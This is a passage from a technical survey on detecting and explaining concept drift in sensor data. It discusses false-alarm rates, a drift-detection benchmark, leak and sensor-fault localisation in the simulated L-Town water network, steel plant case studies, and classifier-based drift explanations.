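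$$\text{trace}(K_X H K_T H), \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying by $H$ subtracts the average similarities, and the trace then adds up the products of matching entries in the two tables. The result is large if readings taken close together in time also tend to have similar values. A permutation test, which shuffles the times among the readings, shows how large it would be by chance.

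This method doesn't require guessing where to split the data, and it can handle gradual and recurring drift. Hinder and colleagues point out that it usually needs more data than the two-window tests to reach the same certainty.

### Twenty-eight false alarms a day

Each of the 29 pressure sensors in the L-Town network delivers 96 readings a day. If the monitoring system tests every sensor after every reading, it runs 29 × 96 = 2,784 tests a day. At the 1% significance level, each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, so the operator can expect about 28 false alarms a day (2,784 × 0.01).

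The alarms would come in clusters. Two one-week windows that end 15 minutes apart share 671 of their 672 readings, so successive tests give nearly identical results. There may be several quiet days, then a long run of alarms from one unusual stretch of data.

A common correction divides the significance level by the number of sensors, which reduces the expected false alarms to about one a day across the network. To allow only one false alarm in 100 days, the engineer would have to divide by all 2,784 tests, giving a level of about 0.0000036. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold for one-week windows would then rise from 0.083 to 0.137, and the detector would miss more small leaks.

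Running fewer tests also reduces false alarms. Testing each sensor once a day at the 1% level would give one false alarm every three or four days, but could delay a real alarm by up to a day. A detector called ShapeDD skips most tests by first looking for signs of an abrupt change. When two neighbouring windows slide past such a change, the difference between them rises and falls in a predictable shape, and ShapeDD runs the full test only where it finds that shape. The shape appears only for abrupt changes that are far enough apart, so ShapeDD is less suitable for detecting a slowly growing leak.

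### Correlated readings and daily cycles

The figure of 28 assumes that each test has a 1% false-alarm rate. The usual tests achieve that rate only when readings are independent, and successive pressure readings are correlated. If each reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step, the average of 672 readings is about as uncertain as the average of 35 independent ones. Using 35 instead of 672 in the KSWIN formula raises the threshold from 0.083 to 0.36. This is a rough guide, because the correction strictly applies to averages, but it suggests that the standard threshold would treat a lot of ordinary variation as drift.

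Permutation tests have the same weakness. Shuffling individual readings breaks up runs of similar values, so the shuffled data vary less from window to window than the real data. The dependence test is especially vulnerable because neighbouring readings are close in time and similar in value even without drift. Shuffling whole days or weeks instead preserves most of the runs but leaves far fewer units to shuffle.

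*An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) compares methods on real computer network traffic and finds that a detector that assumes independent readings produces greatly inflated statistics. Correcting for dependence between readings reduces power somewhat, mostly for changes that are already hard to detect.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 0.68 to 0.99 on two real data streams. The researchers had set the alarm thresholds on shuffled data, then applied them to the streams in their original order. Dependence between readings explained only part of the false-alarm rates, because the streams also contained real drift besides the change the researchers were looking for. Setting new thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms but left almost no power to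 detect that change.

Researchers who work with synthetic data can easily miss problems caused by correlation between successive samples. *CaDrift* (2026) tested popular generators of synthetic data streams and found no such correlation in their output.

Daily and weekly cycles cause a different kind of false alarm. Vaquet and colleagues first subtracted a standard week from the pressure readings in a simulated year without leaks. This left a slow seasonal wave, which a detector could flag as drift. Subtracting the previous week removed more of the long-term trend, but the remaining fluctuations were stronger at some times of day than at others. Comparing whole weeks of unadjusted readings, as in the earlier table, worked best. Public holidays and heatwaves would presumably still cause false alarms.

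### The KDD 2026 benchmark

To score a detector, researchers need to know when drift happened, but with real data they rarely do. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) therefore inserted drift into real data for *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, presented at the data-mining conference KDD. They shuffled each of seven datasets, including electricity prices, gas-sensor readings and weather records, to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through.

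There were four kinds of change:

- They removed all samples in which one input was above its earlier median, much as if a sensor had stopped reporting high values.
- They reordered the inputs, as if someone had swapped the cables.
- They made one class of outcome rarer.
- They gave one class a different label and left the inputs alone.

Each change had an abrupt and a gradual version, and the researchers ran 50 trials for each dataset and type of drift. They tested 14 detectors, most of which watched the errors of a decision-tree classifier. To avoid tuning a detector on the data used to test it, they chose its settings using the other six datasets. An alarm counted as correct only if it came between the start of the drift and a set time after the drift was complete.

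The table gives the average rank of six detectors by F1 score, where 1 is best. The first number in each cell is for abrupt drift and the second for gradual drift.

| Detector | High values removed | Inputs reordered | Class made rarer | Class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 4.4 / 5.9 | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.9 / 5.0 | 1.1 / 1.9 |
| STEPD | 3.4 / 5.4 | 3.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 5.2 | 2.4 / 2.0 |
| ADWIN | 4.1 / 6.0 | 7.6 / 11.2 | 4.1 / 6.8 | 7.1 / 7.9 |
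| Page-Hinkley | 13.1 / 10.9 | 12.9 / 12.4 | 11.6 / 9.7 | 10.1 / 11.1 |
| STUDD | 6.4 / 4.2 | 6.8 / 7.6 | 9.9 / 7.1 | 9.6 / 8.1 |
| ABCD(X) | 12.7 / 13.0 | 1.0 / 3.3 | 13.1 / 13.0 | 13.1 / 13.1 |

SEED and STEPD were the most consistent detectors. SEED is similar to ADWIN but considers fewer places to split its window. STEPD uses a standard test for two proportions to compare the model's recent accuracy with its earlier accuracy. Most detectors, including these two, scored lower on gradual drift than on abrupt drift.

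ABCD(X), which uses only the inputs, ranked first in every case of abrupt reordering and near the bottom when the class labels changed. No adjustment could make it detect the relabelling, because the inputs stayed exactly the same. STUDD, which also works without labels, did poorly on abrupt label changes too. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that detectors that work without labels do better on changes to the inputs, but the table supports this only in part, because ABCD(X) was also among the worst when high values disappeared, which is a change to the inputs.

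Page-Hinkley performed poorly in the benchmark even after tuning, but there it was monitoring a classifier's errors. The worked example above applies it to an easier task, monitoring a pressure with a known normal level, and the cold-rolling study applied it successfully to differences between distributions.

Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge two features of the benchmark that limit how well its results apply to plants. Shuffling the data removed the correlations and cycles that cause so many false alarms, and the classifier received the true label straight after each prediction. Few plants have data without such patterns or get labels that quickly. The two best detectors, SEED and STEPD, both depend on labels, so they may be unavailable where labels are slow or expensive. The ranks also only compare detectors with each other, so even the best of the 14 might be too unreliable for a control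 room.

Other evaluations use different measures. Khan and Sadaoui judged detectors by how well a classifier performed when it retrained after each alarm. FTDD, a detector based on Fisher's exact test, had the best average on artificial data with abrupt drift, but the lowest of its group on two real datasets. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts repeated alarms for the same drift separately from false alarms. That distinction seems useful for a control room, where repeated alarms about one leak are a nuisance but are not false.

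### Detecting leaks in a simulated water network

In their leak study, Vaquet and colleagues kept the time order and cycles that the KDD benchmark removed. They simulated 364 days of readings from L-Town's pressure sensors. Each scenario contained one leak, which began at some point in the year and lasted until the end. They repeated this for each of the area's 764 pipes and for four leak sizes, from 7 to 19 mm across.

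The detectors were evaluated by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with a leak than to a randomly chosen case without one. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The detectors that monitor prediction errors used models that predict each sensor's reading from those of all the others. The researchers trained the models on two leak-free weeks and did not update them, so that a slowly growing leak could not become part of the normal pattern. The detectors performed reasonably well on leaks of about 15 to 19 mm, but only slightly better than chance on small leaks. The models kept predicting accurately after a small leak had begun, so their errors hardly rose.

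The detectors that compared the distributions of two one-week windows did better at every leak size. When the boundary between the windows fell exactly at the start of the leak, D3 reliably detected even the 7 mm leaks. The dependence test scored lower, probably because it analyses all the data as one block and so does not benefit from windows that match the weekly cycle.

In practice nobody knows when a leak began, so the newer window will usually contain some days from before it. Three days after a leak began, most of the methods gave reasonable scores for all but the smallest leaks. The linear version of D3 could detect the smallest leaks after five days. For large leaks, this version still gave reasonable scores when only one day of the newer week contained the leak.

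These results are a good reason to compare distributions, at least in water networks. Knowing the system also helped, since much of the improvement depended on choosing windows that matched the weekly cycle.

The ROC-AUC scores do not show how many false alarms an operator would get, because they summarise performance over all possible thresholds and a utility has to choose one. The leaks were also fairly large. At a pressure of 50 metres, a round 7 mm hole would leak roughly 0.7 litres a second, about seven times as much as the median leak in the Chinese repair register described earlier. All the data came from a simulation, with sensors in optimal positions.

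### Results from steel plants

Published results from industrial plants are closer to real conditions, but researchers usually report how well a model predicts after it adapts rather than how well drift is detected. This is because nobody has a full list of the true changes in a working plant.

*Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* used about seven months of records from a sintering plant in China. The researchers divided the records into 2,283 production cycles of roughly two hours each, leaving out start-ups and shutdowns. They trained a model on the first 1,500 cycles to predict five quality measures, such as iron and calcium oxide content, then replayed the rest in order.

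The detector calculates MMD between the latest five cycles and the five cycles at the time of the last drift-triggered update. It uses only the inputs, so it does not have to wait for laboratory results. A value of 0.05 counts as mild drift, 0.12 as moderate and 0.2 as severe, and more severe drift triggers a larger update to the model. At least three cycles must pass between updates. Five cycles is a small sample, about ten hours of production, and the thresholds are fixed numbers, not set by a statistical test. With windows of that size, an average similarity of 0.8 between independent cycles would give an expected MMD² of 0.08 without any drift, enough to count as mild. Whether this happened depends on how similar the plant's cycles normally are. The researchers found that shorter windows could trigger too many updates and longer ones delayed the response.

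The study also compared six models on the data in their original time order and on a shuffled version, and all six did worse on the data in their original order. The adaptive model's average percentage error rose only from 1.09% on shuffled data to 1.18% on ordered data, while a standard recurrent network's rose from 1.44% to 4.23% and another method's rose from 1.31% to 13.57%. A plant that tested its models on shuffled data would have greatly underestimated the error of most of them.

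Adaptation clearly helped, but for total iron content the adaptive model still did worse than always predicting the average of the test data. The study also gives no rate of false alarms or missed changes, because there was no independent record of when the process had changed.

The other study, *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025), comes closer to live use. Bayram, Ahmed and Hallin built a drift detector into a system that monitors a furnace's vacuum pumps at the Swedish steelmaker Uddeholm. Each pumping cycle lasts up to 20 minutes, and sensors record the pressure every tenth of a second. A model uses the first two minutes of data to predict the lowest pressure the cycle will reach, so staff can stop a bad cycle early.

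The detector measures how much the distribution of recent data differs from a reference, and compares that difference with those it calculated earlier. At three levels of sensitivity, it triggered 9, 14 and 20 updates. The most sensitive setting gave the most accurate predictions, explaining about 94% of the variation in the lowest pressure. A system that updated 30 times on a fixed schedule explained about 92%. The detector did better with fewer updates, which is some evidence that it triggered them at useful times.

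Bayram and colleagues do not show that all 20 alarms corresponded to real changes in the pumps. They report prediction errors and processing times but not the numbers of false alarms or missed drifts, and the plant data are confidential. The system handles readings in real time, but the comparison probably used recorded data, because every method had the same training and test splits.

There is therefore good evidence from simulations and some from recorded plant data, but neither steel study shows how often the alarms are right in live operation, which is probably the first thing an operator would ask.

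### When the true values arrive late

At Uddeholm, the true value is available as soon as the pumping cycle ends. In sintering, it comes from a laboratory, and a detector that monitors prediction errors cannot calculate them until the result arrives. WSTD, a close relative of STEPD, compares the latest 30 predictions with earlier ones by default. With one sample every two hours, a plant would need 60 hours to fill that window with data from after a change, plus the laboratory's delay. Large errors might trigger an alarm sooner, but a modest change could affect days of production before it is detected.

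Until labels arrive, a detector can monitor the inputs, as the sintering system does. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this approach on about 590,000 card transactions from a fraud-detection dataset, inserting drift and simulating periods of 30 to 180 days without labels. A combination of indicators that needed no labels detected every case in which the inputs changed, whether or not the relation between inputs and outcome also changed, but none in which only that relation changed.

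Fraud differs from steelmaking, notably because fraudsters adapt on purpose, but a steel plant faces the same limit, as in the earlier example of the swapped cat and dog labels. If a supplier's ore contains an impurity that no sensor measures, the plant has to get true values sooner to detect the effect, for example by sending extra samples from each new delivery to the laboratory.

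## Explaining drift with a model that predicts when a reading was taken

Once a detector has signalled drift and estimated when it began, the operator still has to find out what changed. Somebody can look through the plots from six pressure sensors, but with dozens this is slow, and it can fail when every sensor stays in its usual range and only the relation between sensors has changed.

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, make use of tools that already exist for explaining machine-learning models. Their method, model-based drift explanation, has three steps:

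1. Label each reading "before" or "after", depending on which side of the detected change it falls. A reading can include the values of all sensors at one moment.
2. Train a classifier to predict the label from the reading alone, without its date.
3. Explain how the classifier separates the two groups.

The paper's example is a webcam at a zoo. If the keepers replace the red foxes in an enclosure with grey ones, a classifier can use the colour of a fox to tell whether a picture was taken before or after the change, and an explanation of the classifier will highlight the fur. Pictures of animals that stayed throughout can't be dated this way.

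An engineer should remove timestamps and running totals, such as a water meter's, from the classifier's inputs. The classifier could use a running total to date every reading perfectly, but the operator would learn nothing from the result.

### Why predictable dates indicate drift

Without drift, a reading carries no information about which window it came from, so no classifier can do better on new readings than a guess that ignores the reading. Such a guess is right half the time if the two windows are the same size. Accuracy reliably above that level is evidence of drift, and the D3 detector relies on the same fact. The readings used to measure accuracy must be new to the classifier, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training data and date all of it correctly even when nothing has changed.

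Bayes' theorem shows why explaining the classifier also explains the drift. For a time window $W$ and a set of readings $A$,

$$P(X \in A \mid T \in W) = \frac{P(X \in A)}{P(T \in W)}\,P(T \in W \mid X \in A).$$

The left side is how often readings of type $A$ occur during the window. The fraction depends only on how common such readings are overall and how much of the data comes from the window, so only the last factor, the probability of the window given the reading, contains information about drift. The classifier estimates this probability.

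Drift can be present even when the classifier's accuracy is at chance level. The classifier may be too simple or have too little data, and windows of uneven size can also hide a change. With 900 readings before and 100 after, a classifier that always answers "before" is right 90% of the time. If one kind of reading has a 30% chance of being "after" instead of the usual 10%, there is drift, but "before" is still the best answer, so accuracy stays at 90%. The method therefore uses the classifier's estimated probabilities as well as its answers.

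Correlated readings can cause false detections of drift. A random split might put the 7:00 reading in the training data and the 7:15 reading in the test data. The two are nearly identical, so the classifier can date the second by its resemblance to the first and beat chance even if there is no lasting change in the network. Holding out whole days for testing reduces this problem.

### An example with 200 readings

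Suppose the water company takes 100 readings from sensor 2 before a change and 100 after it, half of them at night.

| | Before | After | Chance of "after" | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure at night | 5 | 45 | 0.9 | 0.37 |
| Normal pressure at night | 45 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Daytime | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |

The best possible rule labels low night readings as "after", normal night readings as "before" and daytime readings as either. It is right for 45 + 45 + 50 = 140 of the 200 readings, or 70%.

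The last column measures how far each group's chance of "after" is from the prior, the 50% that applies to a reading picked at random. If $p$ is the group's chance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}.$$

For low night pressure this is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A kind of reading that occurs in only one of the windows has the maximum value, ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In their survey, Hinder and colleagues divide by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which they call informativity. Both night groups score 0.53 and the daytime group scores 0. The average over all readings is 0.27, and an average of zero would mean no drift.

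The drift therefore lies in the night readings. Normal night pressure scores as high as low night pressure because normal pressure at night used to be common and has become rare. A leak runs all day, but in this example the swings in daytime demand hide it. The method finds where a change shows up in the data, but the change may also affect the plant at other times or in other places.

### Drift locus and drift segmentation

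Drift localization means finding the part of the data space that drift affects. A drift locus is a set $L$ of possible readings such that the distribution of readings outside $L$ does not change over time and the share of readings inside $L$ stays constant. The set of all possible readings always meets this definition, so the useful one is the minimal drift locus. This locus is unique and lies inside every other drift locus, except perhaps for readings with zero probability. It is empty only when there is no drift.

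In the example, the minimal drift locus consists of all the night readings. They make up half of each window, and the daytime readings do not change. The low night readings alone would not be enough, because their share rises from 5% to 45%.

A drift segmentation divides the data space into segments with no drift inside them. Formally, it assigns each reading $X$ to a segment $L(X)$ such that

$$P(T \mid L(X)) = P(T \mid X).$$

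The three rows of the table form a drift segmentation if the readings within each row look alike before and after the drift, even if a row becomes more or less common. Once we know which segment a reading belongs to, its exact value tells us nothing more about when it was taken.

Segmentation is more useful for slow changes. As sensor 4 ages, its whole range of readings moves gradually, so the minimal drift locus may cover the entire data space, which would not help the operator. No single date divides "before" from "after" either. For such cases, Hinder and colleagues train a decision tree to predict the time a reading was taken, along with that time's square and higher powers, and use the tree's leaves as segments. This requires no drift detector. One segment might contain values typical of spring and another values typical of autumn.

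### Deciding which readings are affected

Small groups of readings produce misleading estimates. If three of four similar readings come from after the change, the estimated probability that such a reading is from after the change is 0.75 and the divergence is 0.13 nats, but a split at least that uneven happens by chance five times in eight. A permutation test can check whether the divergence is larger than chance would explain.

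Finding the affected readings usually takes more data than detecting that something changed. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) simulates data with five categories, two of which drift. With 500 readings in each window, the test detected the drift decisively, but the method identified exactly those two categories only 61% of the time. This rose to 83% with 1,000 readings and 98% with 5,000.

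Grouping the readings is part of the difficulty. Some older methods split the data space down the middle of each dimension, or compare each reading with its nearest neighbours, without using the dates, so their groups may mix affected and unaffected readings. A decision tree trained to predict the dates forms better groups, but because it forms them around unusual dates, testing them on the same readings would exaggerate the drift. Setting readings aside for the test leaves fewer for building the tree and only a handful in each group.

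*Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier on some of the readings instead of testing each group separately. It uses the remaining readings, the calibration set, to judge the classifier's scores. For a new reading, it calculates a p-value for each label by counting how many calibration readings with that label scored at least as low. If a label's p-value is very small, the method can rule out that label, so the reading is probably affected by drift.

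Suppose the 200 readings in the example are the calibration set. The classifier gives a new low night reading a 10% chance of being "before". Only 5 of the 100 "before" readings scored that low, so the p-value for that label is (5 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.06. For a daytime reading, both labels have a p-value of about 0.55, so the method can't rule out either. More data would hardly lower the night reading's p-value, because one in twenty of the old readings looked like this. The method ranks the night readings correctly, but an engineer who insisted on the usual 5% level would dismiss them.

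The researchers repeat the procedure on random samples of the data and take the median p-value for each reading. They tested the method only on images. On two datasets with 60 images per window and 10 affected images in total, it beat the alternatives when it used small neural networks. They also built a harder dataset in which fish face one way before the change and the other way after. No method did better than chance on this dataset until each window had 250 images, with 98 affected in total. Decision trees worked best on it, and the neural-network version did worse than an older method. An engineer probably cannot know in advance which classifier will suit a particular fault.

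### Feature importance

A feature is one of the classifier's inputs, such as a sensor's reading or the time of day. Permutation feature importance measures how much shuffling one feature's values among the readings worsens the classifier's predictions.

In the example, suppose half of the daytime readings are low and half are normal in both windows. If the pressures are shuffled, the model can no longer tell which window the night readings came from, and its accuracy falls from 70% to 50%. Shuffling the times of day lowers it only to 60%. The operator would see a short list of the drops in accuracy: pressure at sensor 2, 20 points; time of day, 10 points.

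Such a list is quick to produce and works well when each feature is a sensor that somebody can inspect, but it does not show whether the pressure rose or fell. It can also mislead. Time of day scores 10 points although both windows contain the same mix of night and day, because the classifier uses the time only to distinguish unusual low pressures from normal ones. If two neighbouring sensors carry almost the same signal, both can appear unimportant, because the classifier can use one when the other is shuffled.

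In their 2023 paper, Hinder and colleagues tested feature importance by altering one to five features in seven benchmark datasets. They used ROC-AUC to measure how well the importance scores ranked the altered features above the rest. A neural network scored 0.95 when they set one feature to zero and 0.77 when they set five to zero. The hardest change was shuffling a feature's values after a certain date, which preserves the feature's own distribution but breaks its relation to the other features. The neural network then scored 0.59 for one feature and 0.51 for five, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.84 with one shuffled feature. The method is weakest on these changes, which an operator would also struggle to see in plots.

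### A readable decision tree

If the classifier is a small decision tree, the operator can read it directly. For the example, the tree could be written as three rules:

- At night with low pressure, the chance of "after" is 90%.
- At night with normal pressure, it is 10%.
- In the daytime, it is 50%.

This is more informative than the list of features because it gives the direction of the change and the conditions under which it appears. If night pressure were falling, an experienced operator would suspect a leak.

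A decision tree with several hundred end points is no easier to understand than a neural network, and one small enough to read may miss a change that involves many sensors. The choice of sensor can also be arbitrary. If sensors 2 and 3 respond almost equally to a leak, the tree will split on whichever separates the two windows slightly better, and that might change with another week's data.

### Counterfactuals

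A counterfactual is the smallest change that would make the classifier give a different answer. For a reading $x$ from after the drift, the software looks for a reading $x'$ that minimises

$$\ell(h(x'), \text{before}) + c\,d(x', x),$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $\ell$ is a penalty for any answer other than "before", $d$ is the distance between the readings and $c$ sets the balance between them.

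Suppose sensor 2 reads 49.4 metres at 2 am, and the counterfactual is 49.8 metres at the same hour. The operator can tell at once that pressure has dropped. The two readings may understate the drop, because the search stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. Typical night pressure before the leak might have been 50 metres.

Counterfactuals take more computing time than feature importance, and several equally small changes may lead to the same answer. Some of these changes are physically impossible. For example, the classifier might switch its prediction to "before" after a change at a single sensor, while a real leak lowers the pressure at several sensors together. Software can avoid this by choosing counterfactuals only from readings that the sensors took before the drift.

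The method also has to choose which readings to explain, because a hundred pairs would be too many to look through. Hinder and Hammer (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, group the readings and show typical examples, preferring readings that are both common and easy to date. They applied this to electricity data from south-east Australia, comparing records from before and after 2 May 1997, when a new national market opened. The explanation identified demand in Victoria and the transfer of power between states as the features that had changed.

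This result is correct for the data but may not describe the market. In records from before the market opened, the dataset has constant values in place of these Victorian features. Demand in Victoria must have varied before May 1997, so at least some of the drift came from how the records were filled in. A plant that adds a sensor and fills its earlier history with zeros would get the same kind of explanation.

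Counterfactuals can also help find a faulty sensor. In *Contrasting Explanation of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Artelt and colleagues (2022) altered one feature in weather records from Nebraska and checked whether the counterfactuals singled it out. With the affected records correctly marked, the average F1 was 1.00 when the altered feature dropped to zero, 0.90 when it shifted by a fixed amount and 0.87 when it became noisier. Wrongly marking 40% of records as unaffected reduced the score for noise to 0.80 and left the other two unchanged. This suggests that an explanation can still be accurate when the affected records are marked fairly poorly, at least when only one feature has changed.

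All three kinds of explanation describe associations rather than causes. For example, raising the pressure at sensor 2 would not repair the pipe. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) argues that people often need explanations they can act on.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly tries to make explanations easier to read or produce. In *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules*, Basci, Greco and colleagues (2025) turn an image classifier's workings into if-then rules much like the tree above. They trained a model to classify faces as male or female on data without any men wearing earrings. When they then showed it such men, accuracy fell from 98% to 89%. One of the extracted rules associated drift with earrings, a beard and no lipstick, which describes the missing group well. However, the method needs a list of concepts, such as "earrings", in advance. Engineers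 could supply one for a plant, but a new kind of fault might involve something not on the list.

Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, study how drift changes a predictive model already in use. They find a single counterfactual change that works for a whole group of similar cases, then compare it before and after the model adapts. In a steel mill, for example, a group of defective strips might have passed inspection with slightly less rolling force before the drift, but might need a much larger reduction afterward. They tested the method on synthetic data with few features.

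They also found that a standard method of generating counterfactuals was unstable. Changing only the random seed produced very different counterfactuals and therefore different groups. This is a serious concern in practice because two runs on the same readings could point an operator to two different problems. They replaced the method with one that stays closer to the actual data.

In *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection*, Drago, Lorusso and colleagues (2026) use feature importance to detect drift as well as explain it. Their system monitors computer networks for attacks. For each new batch of data, it calculates how much the attack classifier relies on each feature and compares the result with a reference batch. It divides the change in each feature's importance by the larger of the old and new values, so a fall from 0.4 to 0.1 counts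 as 0.75. It then averages these changes over the most important features and passes the average to KSWIN, which determines whether to raise an alarm.

This method needs no true labels, and each alarm lists the features responsible. But it will miss changes that don't affect how the classifier uses its features. The researchers used a standard set of network-traffic records, so it is unclear how well the method would handle the daily cycles of a water network.

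### Why a leak should be near the most important sensor

Feature importance should find a faulty sensor, since only that sensor's readings change. To locate a leak this way, the water company needs some reason to believe that the sensor most useful for predicting when readings were taken is near the leak.

The decay theorem of Vaquet and colleagues provides one. With $C$ for the carry-over of pressure differences and $k$ for the largest number of neighbours, as before, a leak of size $a$ has a long-run effect on the pressure at a junction $d$ pipes away of less than

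$$\frac{B\,a^{\alpha}\,(C(k+1))^{d}}{1 - C(k+1)}.$$

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Apart from the leak, demand is constant. In practice this means using averages over a long enough period for the daily swings to cancel out.
- If two different patterns of pressure meet the same demand, the total difference between them shrinks to at most $C$ times its size in one time step, and $C$ is less than $1/(k+1)$.
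- A small change in demand has a small immediate effect. A change of size $a$ alters the pressures by at most $B a^{\alpha}$ in one step, where $B$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, or equal to 1.

If no junction has more than four neighbours, the theorem applies only when $C$ is below 0.2. With $C = 0.1$, the limit on the leak's effect halves with every pipe, so five pipes away it is 1/32 of its value at the leak. With $C = 0.25$, differences still die out quickly, but the theorem does not apply. Vaquet and colleagues argue that such assumptions are reasonable for networks that settle into a steady state, but they do not estimate $C$ for L-Town.

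The proof shows that the largest effect at each distance gets smaller as the distance grows. The nearest sensor may still not change most, because a sensor two pipes away on a side branch could respond less than one three pipes away on the main. The theorem also does not cover noise or changing demand, which can make a distant sensor look important by accident. It makes the approach plausible, but experiments have to show whether it works.

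### Leaks in the simulated L-Town network

Vaquet and colleagues tested the method in the part of L-Town with 29 pressure sensors. Each simulation covered one month and included one leak, which began at a random time and lasted until the end. They trained several kinds of classifier to separate readings from before and after the leak began, and chose the sensor with the highest importance score. They also tested two simpler methods, which chose the sensor with the largest change in average pressure or the largest Kolmogorov-Smirnov difference.

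The table gives the main results and the results for faulty sensors. A step is one pipe on the shortest route between the leak and the chosen sensor. Extra trees are a version of a random forest with more randomness in the splits. Built-in importance measures how much a sensor contributes to the trees' splits.

| Method | Average steps from leak | Average number of closer sensors | F1 for sensor faults, water | F1 for sensor faults, power |
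|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.8 | 14.0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Change in average | 7.7 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 8.0 | 2.1 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Random forest, permutation importance | 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Extra trees, built-in importance | 5.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Linear support vector machine | 7.1 | 1.7 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression | 9.4 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

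The best classifier chose a sensor 5.1 steps from the leak on average, compared with 7.7 steps when choosing by the change in average pressure. But every method except random choice had a median of 5 steps, and each of them chose the sensor nearest the leak in at least half of the cases. The tree-based classifiers did better on average because they made fewer large errors. This is valuable, since a large error could send a repair crew to the wrong part of town.

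With only 29 sensors for 661 junctions, no method could get much closer than five steps. The crew would still have to search the streets around the chosen sensor, for instance with acoustic equipment.

An operator who wants several candidate sensors might prefer a simpler method. Vaquet and colleagues counted how many of the three sensors nearest the leak appeared in each method's top three. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov method averaged 1.9, while the random forest with permutation importance averaged 1.3. This is probably because a classifier that already has the best sensor gains little from neighbouring sensors, so they get low importance scores even though the leak affects them.

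Accuracy also varied across the network. Leaks near the inlet were hard to locate, probably because the strong inflow hides a small loss of water. The researchers could not explain why the method also did badly in some other areas.

The experiment gave every method the exact time the leak began. A real detector might be late, and then the "before" window would contain readings from the leaking network. In the example with 200 readings, if 40 of the 100 "before" readings were taken after the leak began, the expected number of low night readings labelled "before" would rise from 5 to 21. The chance that a low night reading is labelled "after" would fall from 0.9 to 0.68, and the divergence would fall from 0.37 to 0.07 nats. The method could still work, but it might not distinguish a small leak from noise.

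The paper is inconsistent about the number of runs. The text describes 230 scenarios for each pipe and leak size, from 23 month-long windows with ten random starting times each. The caption of the results table gives 42 runs over 764 nodes, but the area has 661 nodes and 764 pipes. Even the smaller figure implies about 32,000 runs in total, so the averages are probably stable. But all the runs used the same year of demand data, and the results might differ in another year, for example one with an unusual summer.

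### Faulty sensors in water and power networks

Finding a faulty sensor in L-Town was much easier than finding a leak. The best classifier reached an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.88 for the change in average. In an earlier demonstration on L-Town, Hinder and colleagues used a random forest that updated as readings arrived, so it needed no drift detector. It correctly identified two faulty sensors, with some delay.

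Vaquet and colleagues repeated the sensor-fault experiment on a simulated 400-volt power grid with 58 nodes, five of which had sensors. The best F1 was only 0.66. Each node in the grid represents one household, whose demand jumps whenever somebody switches on an oven. A node in the water network represents several households, whose combined demand is smoother. The low score suggests that a method that works for water may not work equally well for electricity.

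The linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the readings, failed in both networks. In the power grid they did about as well as choosing a sensor at random. In the water network, comparing averages reached 0.88, so most faults must have left a pattern that a linear model could in principle use. The problem may be that the researchers ranked sensors by the size of their weights. A sensor that suddenly drops from 50 metres to zero needs only a tiny weight to separate the two windows, so it would rank low. If so, rescaling the readings might help. The researchers attribute the weaker results on leaks to linear models being unable to learn the more complex relations between sensors.

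### Tests on real networks

No one appears to have published a test of model-based drift explanation on a working water network or power grid. Later studies of related problems used other methods. *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (2025) presents one for detecting and locating contamination while sensors drift, tested on two networks described as realistic. Melnikov and colleagues used a statistical method to locate leaks in L-Town. Their errors were larger with noisier sensors and smaller leaks, and several leaks at once were harder to locate than one. Vaquet and colleagues simulated only one leak at a time, but an old network may have many.

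L-Town is at least a demanding simulation by the field's standards. *Challenges, Methods, Data* (2024), a survey of machine learning in water networks, reports that researchers often test leak-finding methods on very small networks with highly simplified demand.

A utility could test the method on real data by running it on pressure records from around past repairs, without revealing where the crews had dug, and measuring the distance from the chosen sensor to the repair. The leaks' starting times would be uncertain, and some leaks would be too small to show up in the records, but operators would face the same conditions in practice.

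## Causal explanations of drift

A list of changed variables may not tell an operator what to repair. Suppose a crew starts to keep the valve on one of the district's mains half closed for most of the day. Flow through the main falls, and pressure drops at the sensors beyond it. Comparing old and new readings would show changes in valve position, flow and pressure, but only the valve needs correcting. Running a pump faster would restore some of the pressure but leave the valve half closed.

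The invented counts below cover 100 readings from before the change and 100 from after it.

| Valve position | Low flow before | Low flow after |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 9 of 90 | 2 of 20 |
| Half closed | 9 of 10 | 72 of 80 |
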